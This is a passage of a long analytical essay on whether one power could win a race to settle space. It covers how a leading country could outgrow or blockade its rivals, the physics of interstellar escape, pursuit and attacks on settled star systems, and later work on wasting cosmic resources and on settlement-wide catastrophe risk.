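The formula gives A infinite output after 16 years and eight months, so it must break down before then. A would pull ahead even if growth stopped accelerating earlier, because B follows the same curve eight years and four months behind. If growth stopped accelerating once output doubled every year, A would reach that pace first and double about eight times before B reached it. A would end up with about 320 times B's output, or 99.7% of the total. If growth never got faster than a doubling every five years, A would end up with only 76% of the total.

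### What the leader would have to give up

The example assumes that A and B don't trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and if it cut itself off, the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest, a leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with partners. Davidson says that the United States and its allies already have that much. He also notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and says a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. This works only if the ratio of US output to everyone else's rises eightfold, because eight times a 25% share would exceed total world output.

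Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced computer chips alone. Davidson imagines a split that temporarily cuts everyone's output to a third. By his formula, this would delay A's runaway growth by 33 years if it happened at the start of the example, but would set A back about three years if it happened once A's output was doubling every year. A leader would therefore do better to separate late or gradually, or to use the threat of separation to get a trade deal that preserved its lead.

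Davidson is least sure about the effect of other countries copying the leader's technology. Countries behind the frontier can adopt technology without inventing it, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. A rival can hack, spy, train its AI systems on the output of the leader's, or buy a robot and take it apart. The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by showing, say, German manufacturers how to build better robots. Those robots would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban sales that make the United States richer.

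A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to stop during an intelligence explosion, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a workforce of AI systems. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. The commenter may be right about spies, but the argument doesn't cover cases like the German factory, where the leader's companies hand over the technology on purpose.

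Davidson tentatively concludes that the United States or China could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the United States and its allies would most likely do this as a bloc, extending today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power at home might also make the effort. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that a single company could outgrow the world. The company might buy $1 trillion of equipment and have nine months before a rival matched its AI. If the equipment doubled every month, the company would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson expected doubling to take about a year, but he later added that faster doubling was more plausible after an intelligence explosion.

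A winning bloc might still split. Davidson raises the objection that if 51 of 100 equal parties can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the other 25. He replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments might hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop a faction from breaking away. But if the members of a winning bloc keep their own rockets, they could still split and race each other to the stars.

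The lead could also be temporary, because the leader would stop growing once it reached the limits of technology, and others could then catch up. Davidson answers that the leader could take the solar system's resources while it was ahead. Even if each country took a share of space equal to its share of output, a leader with 90% of output would keep 90% of space permanently. A country with 60% of output could take more than 90% of space if it could keep the others out, but Davidson leaves open whether it could.

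### Closing the way to space

The United States is well placed to try. *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the country leads the world in launches, mass carried to orbit and number of satellites. *How the US wins against China*, a June 2026 column in Semafor, said that China had not yet developed a reusable rocket. *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)*, a 2026 podcast episode from Forethought, discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying.

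However, if machines in space can copy themselves, a lead of 99 to 1 amounts to fewer than seven doublings. A rival with the other 1% would be less than seven years behind if industry in space doubled every year, and less than seven months behind if it doubled every month. To shut the rival out, the leader would have to stop all of the rival's launches, which the podcast calls "pulling up the ladder".

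Fin Moorhouse examines one method in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). A country could send its own machines into space and then fill low Earth orbit with debris. The expected number of fatal hits on a rocket passing through is

E = nσvT

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-section, v is the speed of the fragments relative to it, and T is the time it spends among them. The chance of getting through is e^(−E). A rocket leaving Earth crosses the crowded region in about eight minutes, so at present it would suffer a fatal hit about once in two million launches. A runaway chain of accidental collisions would probably not close the route either. In a pessimistic case with 500,000 times today's danger, 78% of launches would still succeed.

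Deliberate debris could be much worse. At an average of ten fatal hits per launch, a rival would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance of getting one through. Moorhouse says this would take about 6,000 tons of millimetre-sized particles, but he made a tenfold error in converting kilograms to tons. His formula gives about 58,000 tonnes, or nearly 390 Starship loads instead of 40. Launching that much would cost $58 billion at $1,000 a kilogram, or a little over $1 billion by about 2040 if prices keep falling as he projects. A large state could afford either. But the whole world launched only about 2,000 tonnes of payload in 2024, so other countries would very likely notice and would have time to respond. Moorhouse also thinks the real requirement might be 10 to 1,000 times larger, because he assumed that every particle was the ideal size and every hit was fatal.

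Shielding would make the blockade harder still. A thin outer layer can shatter a fragment and spread its energy over a wide area of the wall behind. Moorhouse calculates that an aluminium wall about 0.7 centimetres thick behind such a layer would stop a two-gram fragment at ten kilometres a second. Protecting a rocket the size of a Falcon 9 would add about ten tonnes at most, since its tanks are already about half a centimetre thick. If shielding stopped 99% of otherwise fatal hits, more than a third of rockets would get through even if the debris were dense enough to cause 100 such hits per launch. Debris that didn't shatter would be harder to stop, and without the outer layer the wall would have to be 4.6 centimetres thick and weigh about 75 tonnes.

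Moorhouse also doubts that the plan makes strategic sense. Other countries could bomb the launch sites or send up their own craft while the route was still open. A leader strong enough to prevent that could probably dominate Earth directly. Launching from the Moon would put the attacker out of easy reach, but the debris would need something to slow it into a low orbit. Loose sand would mostly fall to Earth or stay in elongated orbits. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, he writes that deliberate debris is "much less of a big deal" than he thought before looking into it. He suspects there are better ways to block launches. Forethought's newsletter version adds that armed forces have very likely studied how to stop missiles as they climb.

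The United States is planning one such system. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) models how many space-based interceptors the country would need against different adversaries. These interceptors are satellites designed to ram ballistic missiles while the missiles' engines are still burning. A rocket carrying a replicator also has to climb under power, so similar interceptors might stop it. But a blockade of space fails if one working replicator gets out. If each rocket had a 99% chance of being stopped, a rival that launched 100 would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

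The podcast also discusses how rivals could fight back, through jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites, and whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. A system that could stop every rocket could stop nuclear missiles too, so a rival nuclear power would have a strong reason to act before the system was finished. Parrack expects the United States to build this capability but not use it. In that case, other countries could still reach space despite the US lead in launches.

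Parrack and Davidson also discuss whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. They list possible first-mover advantages, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to improve designs, better space robots, and material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. These would close the gap only if industry grew faster in space than on Earth. Suppose American industry in space starts at a thousandth of the size of China's economy. If it doubles every 7.6 months, as Stone estimates, and China's economy doubles every year, it would take about 17 years to catch up. If growth on Earth stopped after eight doublings for lack of land, it would take about 11 years. Until then, China could use its larger economy to build its own rockets.

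### What it takes to leave

If one country came to dominate Earth, a losing party might still have enough energy to send one probe to another star. Launching one of Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes, which travel at half the speed of light, would take a little less than two years of humanity's present energy use, including losses in the launcher. If solar panels covered all of Earth's land, a party with 1% of their output could collect that much energy in six months, and a party with 0.1% could do so in about five years. So even a leader that produced 99.9% of everything might not be able to count on its rivals lacking the energy to launch a probe.

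Those figures are for a replicator of 30 grams. With a 500-tonne replicator, launching one probe at half the speed of light would take about 86,000 years, even using all of that solar output. But the losers could launch a slower probe. At a tenth of the speed of light, it would weigh about 6,200 tonnes with its braking fuel, and a party with 1% of the output could launch it with about three years' worth of energy. It would take 44 years to reach Alpha Centauri, so the leader would have much longer to respond.

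Besides energy, the weaker party would need a replicator, a launcher and a way off Earth. A launcher is large and easy to attack, so the stronger country could use a blockade to turn its economic dominance into control.

In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) make assumptions much like those of *Eternity in six hours* and conclude that escape would be relatively easy for any reasonably large group already in space. Competing groups would then most likely either flee at a large fraction of the speed of light or expand on a massive scale and claim as much as possible. A powerful group could also expand to stop others from escaping.

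### A chase between the stars

Suppose a fugitive probe leaves at half the speed of light and the leader sends a pursuer at 90% of the speed of light ten years later. By then the fugitive is five light years away. The pursuer gains 0.4 light years every year, so it catches up after 12.5 years, at a break-even distance of 11.25 light years from the Sun.

The next table shows how much the fugitive's speed matters. In each case, the fugitive has a ten-year lead and the pursuer travels at 90% of the speed of light. The last column gives the longest the pursuer could wait before leaving and still reach Alpha Centauri first.

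| Fugitive's speed | Pursuer catches up after | Distance from the Sun | Longest delay for Alpha Centauri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of c | 1.25 years | 1.1 light years | 39 years |
| 50% of c | 12.5 years | 11.25 light years | 3.9 years |
| 80% of c | 80 years | 72 light years | 7 months |
| 89% of c | 890 years | 801 light years | 20 days |
| 90% of c | Never | – | None |

A pursuer that catches up with a probe may still fail to stop it. In the first example, the pursuer would pass the probe at a relative speed of 73% of the speed of light, and hitting it would require knowing its exact position. A sideways push of one metre a second just after launch would put the probe about 700,000 kilometres off its expected path by the time the pursuer drew level, nearly twice the distance from the Earth to the Moon.

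The leader is most likely to notice an escape at launch. Accelerating a fission probe to half the speed of light in one day would take more than 600 times the power that humanity now uses. A coasting probe would be far harder to find. By Sandberg's formula, interstellar gas would heat each square metre of its front with about 2.4 kilowatts, roughly the power of an electric kettle. No telescope in use today could detect that from a light year away. The probe would probably become visible again when it braked, since it would have to burn about 31 tonnes of fuel, but the light would take more than four years to reach the leader from Alpha Centauri.

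The fugitive only needs to stay ahead of its pursuer long enough to reach a star and do something useful there. At half the speed of light, it would reach Alpha Centauri in less than nine years, before the pursuer in the example had left, and would have about six years there before the pursuer arrived. If the leader learned of the escape only when it saw the probe brake, the fugitive would have about nine years there. Stone guesses that settlers need 20 years to make a star hard to take, so neither delay would give the fugitive enough time.

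Fleeing again might be enough for the weaker party. If it started with one square kilometre of collectors near Alpha Centauri and its industry doubled every month, it could gather the energy for one fusion probe in about a year and a half. If its industry doubled every 7.6 months, that would take about nine years. The second probe could travel at 80% of the speed of light, and the leader would again have to find out where it was going.

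A fugitive that fled to another galaxy would have more places to hide, but it would lose its head start. A leading country with a full Dyson swarm wouldn't have to search for the fugitive, because it could send fusion probes to every galaxy the fugitive could reach. The probes would reach a galaxy 2.5 million light years away nearly 1.9 million years before the fugitive did.

A slow fugitive also can't flee beyond the reach of a faster pursuer, because the faster probe can travel farther. Even if both travelled at almost the speed of light, a ten-year lead would let the fugitive reach only about 30 galaxies that the pursuer couldn't.

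### How complete control would have to be

How much one escape matters depends mainly on how soon the leader plans to launch its own probes. With a 30-gram replicator, the fugitive would reach Alpha Centauri in about nine years. Its industry would then need to double about 42 times to build 0.01% of a Dyson swarm, which would be enough to launch probes to most of the galaxy within weeks. The fugitive could become a serious rival about 12 years after leaving the Sun if its industry doubled every month, or about 35 years if it doubled every 7.6 months. A leader that launched to the whole galaxy before then, with probes at least as fast, would still arrive first almost everywhere, so it could let a few small groups go and lose only a handful of systems.

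If the leader wanted to wait, for example to spend a century deciding what to do with the stars, it would need much tighter control. If both sides could travel equally fast, a fugitive that escaped early in that century could launch first and reach most of the galaxy before the leader. Even a 2% chance each year that somebody escaped would add up to 87% over the century. The leader could respond by settling the nearest stars and watching them, but those settlers could also break away.

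The people best placed to escape may work for the leading country. A company or military unit that runs its launchers wouldn't have to get past a blockade, as a defeated country would. The leading country would have to watch its own launch crews, and the AI systems that design and fly the probes, at least as closely as it watches its former rivals.

Even one escape could lead to catastrophe. Forethought's essay on putting a "nightwatchman" on every probe cites Stone's list of ways one reckless civilisation might destroy all the others. One is triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Nobody knows whether this is possible. If it is, punishment afterwards would be useless, so a leader would have to prevent every escape or ensure that every departing probe carried a monitor it couldn't remove.

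## An attack on a star system that is already settled

Reaching a star first brings a lasting gain only to a group that can keep it. Sun-like stars shine for billions of years, so even a tiny risk of conquest adds up. To have a better than even chance of keeping a star for a billion years, its owner would need to hold the average risk of losing it below one in 14 million per century. If owners can't manage that, the winners of a race will eventually lose their stars to whoever is strongest later.

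The political scientist Daniel Deudney and the philosopher Émile Torres have warned of wars between planets or even between stars. *Space settlement and the time of perils* argues in reply that long travel times would make such wars difficult, even though they would also prevent any common government from keeping the peace. Sandberg similarly says in *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that a missile fired at somebody on Mars would take months to arrive, which would give the target time to move.

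### An attack across ten light years

Suppose two groups each have a complete Dyson swarm around a Sun-like star, and the stars are ten light years apart. The attacker sees the defender's system as it was ten years ago. A laser beam takes another ten years to get there, so it hits a system that has had 20 years to change. The attacker then waits ten more years to see what happened. A finished swarm would change much less in those 20 years than one still being built, where industry that doubled every 7.6 months would grow about three-billion-fold.

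A beam gives no warning. Stone suggests that a defender could surround its system with debris, which would absorb the start of an attack and give the defender time to respond. Against a laser, the flash from the debris travels no faster than the beam, so the defender gains only the time the beam takes to burn through.

One star produces more than enough energy to wreck another star's swarm of collectors. Melting a kilogram of silicon takes about three megajoules. If the collectors weigh 2.5 kilograms per square metre, melting all of them would take about 14 minutes of a Sun-like star's output, or nearly an hour and a half allowing for losses in the attacker's collectors and lasers. Lasers with mirrors 100 metres wide could keep their beams within a patch about two million kilometres across and sweep it over the swarm. If the defender's collectors had mirrored backs that absorbed only 1% of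 the light, the attacker would need mirrors a kilometre wide and about six days of the star's output.

Projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but they are slower than light. At 90% of the speed of light, a projectile takes just over 11 years to cross ten light years, so a defender that sees the launch has 13 months to prepare. A defender that first sees it a light-hour away has less than seven minutes.

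The defender only has to push a projectile off course, not destroy it. In *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critic objects that deflecting a billion-kilogram projectile would take about 10²⁰ joules, but launching it would take at least 10²⁶, a million times as much. The critic also assumes that the defender has 4,000 seconds to act when the projectile is a light-hour away. A defender at the target would have only 400, because the light from the projectile takes an hour to reach it. It would have to push ten times as hard, which would still leave it with an advantage of 100,000 to one in energy. The attacker's best response is to break the projectile into pieces shortly before it arrives. A one-gram piece would hit with the energy of 28 kilotons of TNT, nearly twice that of the Hiroshima bomb, and the defender would have to find and deflect every piece that was on course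 to hit something.

To take the system, the attacker must also send machines that can stop there, and their braking may give them away. Stone points out that the defender could keep ships outside the system, ready to return and build a new swarm from the debris. If one collector in a thousand survived, the swarm could recover in ten doublings of 7.6 months each, or about six years, before the attacker knew that its first strike had worked. But the attacker could keep firing without waiting to find out. Sweeping the whole swarm once a month would use only about 0.2% of the output of the attacker's star, or about 20% if the collectors had mirrored backs.

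Stone guesses that an attacker would need five times as much energy as a defender with a Dyson swarm, and thinks the ratio could be as high as twenty. He argues that the defender has its resources close by and can repair damage easily, while the attacker must send enough to overcome any defence the system might have by the time its weapons arrive. His ratio looks too favourable to the defender if the swarm stays around its star, where the attacker can aim beams at it. The defender would do better to keep some of its industry and weapons in small habitats that change course at random. If a habitat changed its speed by one metre a second just after the attacker's last look, it would be 630,000 kilometres from its expected position when the beam arrived 20 years later.

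Those hidden weapons also let the defender shoot back at the attacker's swarm. In *Colder wars*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2009) doubts that a victim could do this. He imagines a cold war in space in which attacks can come from many directions, nobody can build fortifications, and the victim may not know whom to blame. A laser beam would show which direction it came from, but a dark projectile might not. His argument is convincing for planets and for swarms in predictable orbits, where each side has reason to strike first, but weaker for a group that has spread out and hidden part of its forces.

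Even at Stone's ratio, a system is safe only from attackers of about its own size. A group that held ten equal systems could bring twice the force he thinks it would need to take an eleventh.

### Destroying the star rather than giving it up

Sandberg assumes that nobody can take a claimed star, because a civilisation able to turn matter into energy could adopt a scorched-earth strategy and waste its resources rather than surrender them. The invader would use up resources on the war and get nothing, so an invader that wanted only resources would have no reason to attack.

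The researcher Carl Shulman discusses the same strategy in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023). He agrees that distance helps the defender, because an attacker needs enormous energy to send anything at close to the speed of light, and a grain of dust can blow it up on the way. But a star shines for billions of years. If an attacker uses a thousand years of one star's output to capture another star for a billion years, it gains more energy than it uses, even if the attack is very inefficient.

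By Shulman's figures, the war uses a millionth of the resources the winner gains, so an attack with a better than one-in-a-million chance of success would, on average, gain more than it used. This is compatible with Stone's estimate. Even if an attacker had to use five or twenty times as many resources as the defender, it could still gain far more than it used, because the star would go on shining long after the war.

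To make such an attack unprofitable, the defender would have to destroy nearly everything. If the star is worth V, the attack costs C and the defender can destroy a share b of the star's value, the attack pays when

(1 − b)V > C

When C is a millionth of V, the defender must be able to destroy more than 99.9999% of the value. Wrecking its own swarm isn't enough, because the invader can build another. Dismantling the star using only its own light would take tens of millions of years. The threat therefore works only if the defender has something like the matter conversion that Sandberg assumes. Shulman suggests putting stars into black holes and quickly extracting most of their usable energy, which is also far beyond any known technology.

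A defender that is about to lose everything gives up nothing by burning its star, so its threat to do so is believable. The threat is less believable if the attacker offers to leave the defender a tenth of the star's output, because the defender would lose that tenth by burning the star. The defender could keep the threat believable by leaving the decision to machines that nobody can overrule, but then a false alarm might destroy the star.

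Sandberg makes an exception for invaders with goals other than resources. A group might attack because it hates what its neighbour is doing or fears being attacked itself, and burning the star might serve its purpose. Such a group doesn't need to send anything that can stop at the system, so it avoids the hardest part of a conquest. Stone adds that attackers could kill people, for example by spreading radiation over a large area, far more easily than they could disable a swarm run by AI, so human settlers would be at a disadvantage. If an attack left a system empty, the next group to arrive would get it.

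Shulman doesn't claim to know whether attack or defence would win. He thinks it is hard to weigh all the factors, especially future technologies.

### War between galaxies

In an 80,000 Hours video recorded in March 2026, Rob Wiblin is more confident, concluding that whoever takes a galaxy first will probably keep it. His argument comes from an essay by Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, which presents a thought experiment about two equally strong civilisations in neighbouring galaxies, 2.5 million light years apart. Each uses the energy of every star in its galaxy and has nothing useful left to invent, and neither can travel faster than light.

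The attacker has the same three options as before, but each is worse over this distance. Its beams would be aimed using information that is five million years old by the time they arrive. A projectile at 90% of the speed of light would give nearly 280,000 years of warning if the defender saw the launch. An invasion fleet would spend thousands of years braking in full view of the defender. Wiblin says that the equipment for stopping would roughly double the fleet's load, but braking with rockets would add far more than that. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probe, for example, weighs 15 tonnes when it sets out and lands only 30 grams.

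Wiblin's defender has to prepare by taking hydrogen out of its stars and spreading it among billions of habitats that move unpredictably, each with enough fuel for billions of years. It also builds sensors far outside the galaxy, hides weapons for a counter-attack and hunts down any enemy replicators that get in. An attacker would then almost certainly use more resources than it could gain. For example, Wiblin says that an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips would end up with more of them by using its own galaxy than by invading another.

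*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, argues that the conclusion is probably right but rejects several of the steps, especially the sharply focused beam. Infrared light from a mirror a thousand kilometres wide would spread over a patch 58 million kilometres across by the time it reached the other galaxy. The critic thinks a sharp focus would need a mirror at least 100 billion kilometres wide, but the critic's own formula gives about 100 million.

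But beams powered by a whole galaxy wouldn't need a sharp focus. Wiblin imagines beams with a combined power of 10³⁵ watts. Even spread across 58 million kilometres, they would deliver nearly 40 trillion watts to each square metre and blow the Earth apart in less than a day. With perfect focus, they would do so in about a millisecond, rather than the few microseconds Wiblin gives.

The attacker would have more trouble aiming. Wiblin assumes it can predict where stars will be in five million years. To place a star inside that patch, it would have to predict the star's average sideways speed to within about 0.2 millimetres a second. The defender could also move the star. If its swarm sent 1% of the starlight out in one direction and the rest evenly in all directions, the recoil would shift the whole system by about 80 billion kilometres in five million years, compared with little more than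 a kilometre in the 20 years of the earlier example. Distance therefore protects a galaxy from its neighbours much better than it protects a star from the next star.

The critic also calls the argument circular because it assumes that the two sides are equally strong. This is an overstatement, since it would still be useful to know that equals can't conquer each other. But that wouldn't show that one galaxy could hold out against an alliance of a hundred. Wiblin would presumably reply that the defender's advantage grows with distance, and that most of the allied galaxies would be very far away.

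A more serious gap is that settlers need time to become the kind of civilisation Wiblin describes. Lifting 1% of a Sun-like star's mass out of its gravity would use all of the star's light for about 300,000 years. A planet like Jupiter could supply hydrogen much sooner, after a few centuries at full power. Until the settlers have spread out, most of what they own is in predictable orbits. Wiblin acknowledges that an unprepared or early civilisation could suffer serious damage, and that humanity is now at its most vulnerable.

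### The first years of a settlement

A rival may arrive within months of the settlers, long before they have built a Dyson swarm, let alone spread across the galaxy. Stone guesses that a settler needs about 20 years to secure a star, which assumes that attackers have the advantage until then.

But the first settler can attack too. The newcomer has to brake, and its exhaust may give away its position. Suppose the first settler began with one square kilometre of collectors at Mercury's distance from a Sun-like star, a year before the newcomer arrived. It would now have about two-thirds of humanity's present power supply if its industry doubled every month, or about nine gigawatts, the output of nine large power stations, if it doubled every 7.6 months. The newcomer might weigh only 30 grams, so either amount could be enough to stop it if the settler found it in time. If attacking is easy in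 these years, the side that finds the other first has the advantage, and the settler has had a year to build telescopes. Stone's 20 years may therefore be much longer than necessary.

The latecomer could instead send some of its probes in without braking. A 15-tonne fusion probe at 80% of the speed of light carries as much energy as 200,000 megatons of TNT. It could destroy the first settler's base and leave the system to the probes that did brake. It would have to find the base from a long way off, though, because at that speed it crosses the distance from the Earth to the Sun in about ten minutes. A single base on an asteroid would be hard to find, and after a few years the settler could have many.

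Neither side can be sure of destroying the other completely. A replicator that landed unseen on a distant comet could start again, so the first settler would have to search its whole system for years. The two sides might end up sharing the star, with whichever had grown faster getting most of it.

New weapons are also most dangerous in this early period. If settlers leave during an intelligence explosion, a rival that leaves two years later might bring weapons they have never heard of, unless the settlers' own research or messages from home have kept them up to date. Wiblin's two civilisations can't surprise each other this way, because both have finished inventing.

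### How the answer changes the race

If settlers can defend a star system strongly from their first months there onward, and everyone's ships have the same top speed, even a one-year head start could decide who owns the galaxy for billions of years. Forethought lists a lasting advantage of defence over attack as one way a concentration of power could become permanently stable.

If attacking a settled system is easier than defending it, arriving first only gives a group more time to grow. A slower group that later had more energy or better weapons could take the system from the first group. Groups would then have less reason to hurry and more reason to build their strength, find allies and agree on ways to prevent war. They might also try to stop each other's launches, since any new settlement could later become a base for an attack.

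The evidence suggests that defence is very strong between mature galaxies but much less certain between neighbouring stars, at least while industry there stays in predictable orbits. Nobody has a good estimate of how strong defence would be in the first years after settlers arrive. A race within the Milky Way might therefore decide only who starts the later contest in a strong position, while a race to other galaxies could have permanent results.

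How long a group has to fortify a distant galaxy before a rival arrives depends on how it got ahead. With faster probes, it can arrive millions of years before the rival, which is enough time to settle the galaxy and spread out. If its only advantage was a year's head start, neither group would have time to fortify the galaxy before they met there.

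## Settlement by rivals with no common rules

A race can also destroy some of what the racers want, whoever wins. Settlers who answer to nobody might burn up the resources of the stars they reach, or use them too early. They might also fight, or set off a disaster that spreads to everyone else.

### Burning the commons

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) presents the best-known model of such waste in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. In his model, probes land at a star, build an industry and launch more probes, most of which fail on the way. Nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so each system goes to whoever arrives first. Settlers differ in how long they stay before launching probes, and in the probes' range, speed and toughness.

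Suppose one probe in ten survives each hop. A patient settlement waits until it can launch 1,000 probes, and founds 100 new settlements. An impatient one launches as soon as it has ten probes. It founds only one settlement on average, but if its industry grows by steady doublings, it launches between six and seven doublings sooner. After enough hops, its descendants are far ahead and take the empty systems. In general, settlers at the front who can found more than one settlement each can use that surplus to move ahead instead. Hanson's main result is therefore that at a stable front, an average of only one probe launched from each system survives to settle another, and the resources spent on the rest are lost.

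Launching sooner from each settlement speeds up expansion most when the hops are short. If probes travel at 80% of the speed of light and each settlement needs 40 years before it can launch more, the frontier advances at only 19% of the speed of light with hops of ten light years. Cutting the wait to 20 years raises this to 31%. With hops of 1,000 light years, the same cut raises the frontier's speed only from 77.5% to 78.7% of the speed of light.

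Settlers at the front would also devote a lot of resources to making their probes tougher. If the danger per light year is constant, halving it cuts the number of probes needed for one survivor to the square root of the original number. If one survivor takes a trillion ordinary probes, it would take only a million that face half the danger, or a thousand that face a quarter of it.

Sandberg describes Hanson's model as pressure to spend more and more resources on settlement, which goes further than Hanson's own result. Hanson's settlers use only the resources that yield a quick return, and he compares them to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. He wanted to explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight if aliens have already passed this way. A settler in a hurry might strip a system's asteroids but wouldn't stay to dismantle its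 star, which holds nearly all the system's mass.

Much would therefore be left for others, but Hanson's settlers might never come back for it, because those who fall behind the front would still want to catch up if they kept their ancestors' preferences. The pessimistic reading is weak here, because a group could program its probes to race until no empty systems were left and then put the remaining resources to other uses. The extra instructions would add almost no weight. A slower wave of settlers could also follow and use what the first wave left behind. Hanson mostly doesn't model slower waves or cooperation between colonies.

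Rules would be hard to impose once settlement was under way. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), a mailing-list post, Hanson says the resources needed to catch settlers who get ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead. The settlement front already moves as fast as it can sustain, so pursuers who go faster lose more probes at each hop than they can replace. Hanson (2008) says what our descendants do will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

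### How much a fast launch has to waste

Sandberg replies that long-range launches involve few generations. His plan with Armstrong needs only two or three generations, whereas crossing the Milky Way in hops of ten light years would take about 10,000, so selection would have little time to change what the settlers want. However, the groups that leave the solar system may already differ, and the fastest can win without evolving along the way.

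Sandberg's argument about energy is stronger. Converting the entire mass of one solar system into probes and launch energy would be enough to send 54,000 tonnes at 96% of the speed of light (γ = 3.7) to each of the 10²² stars he counts in the reachable universe. (He gives a tenth of this figure, which doesn't follow from his formula.) If fusion supplied the energy instead, each star would get a few hundred tonnes.

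Launching probes at even extreme speeds would use up only a tiny fraction of the stars. At a Lorentz factor (γ) of 10⁸, near the limit set by the early universe's radiation, a perfect rocket would need a launch mass of about 6,000 tonnes to land 30 grams. Sending one to each of the 10²² stars would take the mass of three million Suns, or one star in three thousand trillion.

Sandberg makes an exception for the lottery between rivals at the speed ceiling. In economists' standard model of such contests, two equal rivals together use up resources worth half the prize, and ten use up nine-tenths. But rivals can only use resources they already have, so if two groups burned the whole solar system to win the Milky Way, they would lose one star in 100 billion.

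The waste becomes large only if the winners of each system use its resources for the next stage of the race, as Hanson's settlers do. If the first launch targets nearly every star, little is left to race for when the probes land. If probes were very fragile or had a short range, settlement would take many stages, and Hanson's model would describe it better.

### Using resources too early

Sandberg also warns that using resources too early could lose a factor of 10³⁰. The number comes from Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, who suggest that advanced aliens may be waiting for the universe to cool. They assume that nearly anything a civilisation values involves processing information. Computation that can run backwards has no minimum energy cost, but clearing memory and correcting errors do. Erasing one bit takes at least

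E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature of the surroundings that receive the waste heat and k is Boltzmann's constant. The coldest surroundings available everywhere will be the background radiation, which is now at about 2.7 kelvin. As space expands, its temperature will halve roughly every ten billion years. After about a trillion years it will level off near 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, because the accelerating expansion produces a faint radiation of its own. A joule would then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does today.

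Sandberg and colleagues also mention an earlier time to stop waiting. In about 270 billion years, when the universe has cooled to 10⁻⁸ kelvin, computing errors would come mainly from quantum effects instead of heat, and a joule would be enough to erase nearly 300 million times as many bits as now.

Waiting to use energy makes sense only if its owner can keep it safe, and Sandberg and colleagues concede that their hypothesis fails if nobody can reliably protect a settled region. On their figures, waiting adds about 0.7% to the value of a store of energy every 100 million years. If the risk of losing the store is more than about one in 140 million per century, its owner does better on average to use it at once. Rivals who don't trust each other enough to wait could therefore cause enormous losses without a war.

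Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject most of this argument. They point out that waste heat doesn't have to go into the background radiation. A civilisation with a hot body and a cold one can run an engine between them and use it to erase bits until the two bodies reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the bodies are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of the background radiation. The universe is full of matter out of equilibrium, so a civilisation could compute for a very long time without losing anything it could have gained by waiting.

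Waiting pays only when everything the civilisation controls has reached a single temperature. If this matter has temperature T_R and heat capacity C, and the sky has temperature T, the number of bits it can erase is

N = (C ÷ k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

Matter at 300 kelvin allows about ten and a half times as many erasures under a sky at 0.3 kelvin as under one at 3 kelvin. A civilisation that started at 3 kelvin and used each small temperature difference as it appeared would gain almost nothing more. Bennett and colleagues argue that it could put off even this choice by enclosing some of the background radiation in insulated containers, which would give it a new cold body.

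If they are right, the loss comes from letting heat escape into space, not from using resources early. A launch loses some heat, but launching lightweight probes uses only minutes or hours of the Sun's output. An untouched star loses its energy to space anyway, so a civilisation that wanted to save that energy for a trillion years would have to reach the stars and take them apart or put them out.

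The criticism therefore weakens one objection to racing and adds a reason to race. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling sky gives a civilisation an extra incentive to take control of as much matter as possible, even matter that is useless today. They warn that their model treats the background radiation as an unlimited heat sink. If it isn't one, both sides' conclusions may be wrong, so a factor of 10³⁰ is too speculative to settle whether a race would be bad.

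### One disaster among a billion systems

Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that expansion would eventually destroy itself even if nobody wasted anything. The possible causes he lists include vacuum decay, hostile self-replicating machines and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. If any one system could trigger such a disaster, every new settlement would add another chance of one. Stone concludes that if such disasters are possible, the probability that one eventually happens is "effectively 100%".

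If each of n systems independently has a chance p of triggering a disaster in a century, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, the chance with a million systems is 63% per century, a figure Toby Ord gives in a comment on Stone's essay. With the same p and a billion systems, the expected number is 1,000 per century, or one every five weeks, and the chance of a century without any is about one in 10⁴³⁴. To keep the total risk across a billion systems at 1% per century, each system's risk would have to be below one in 100 billion.

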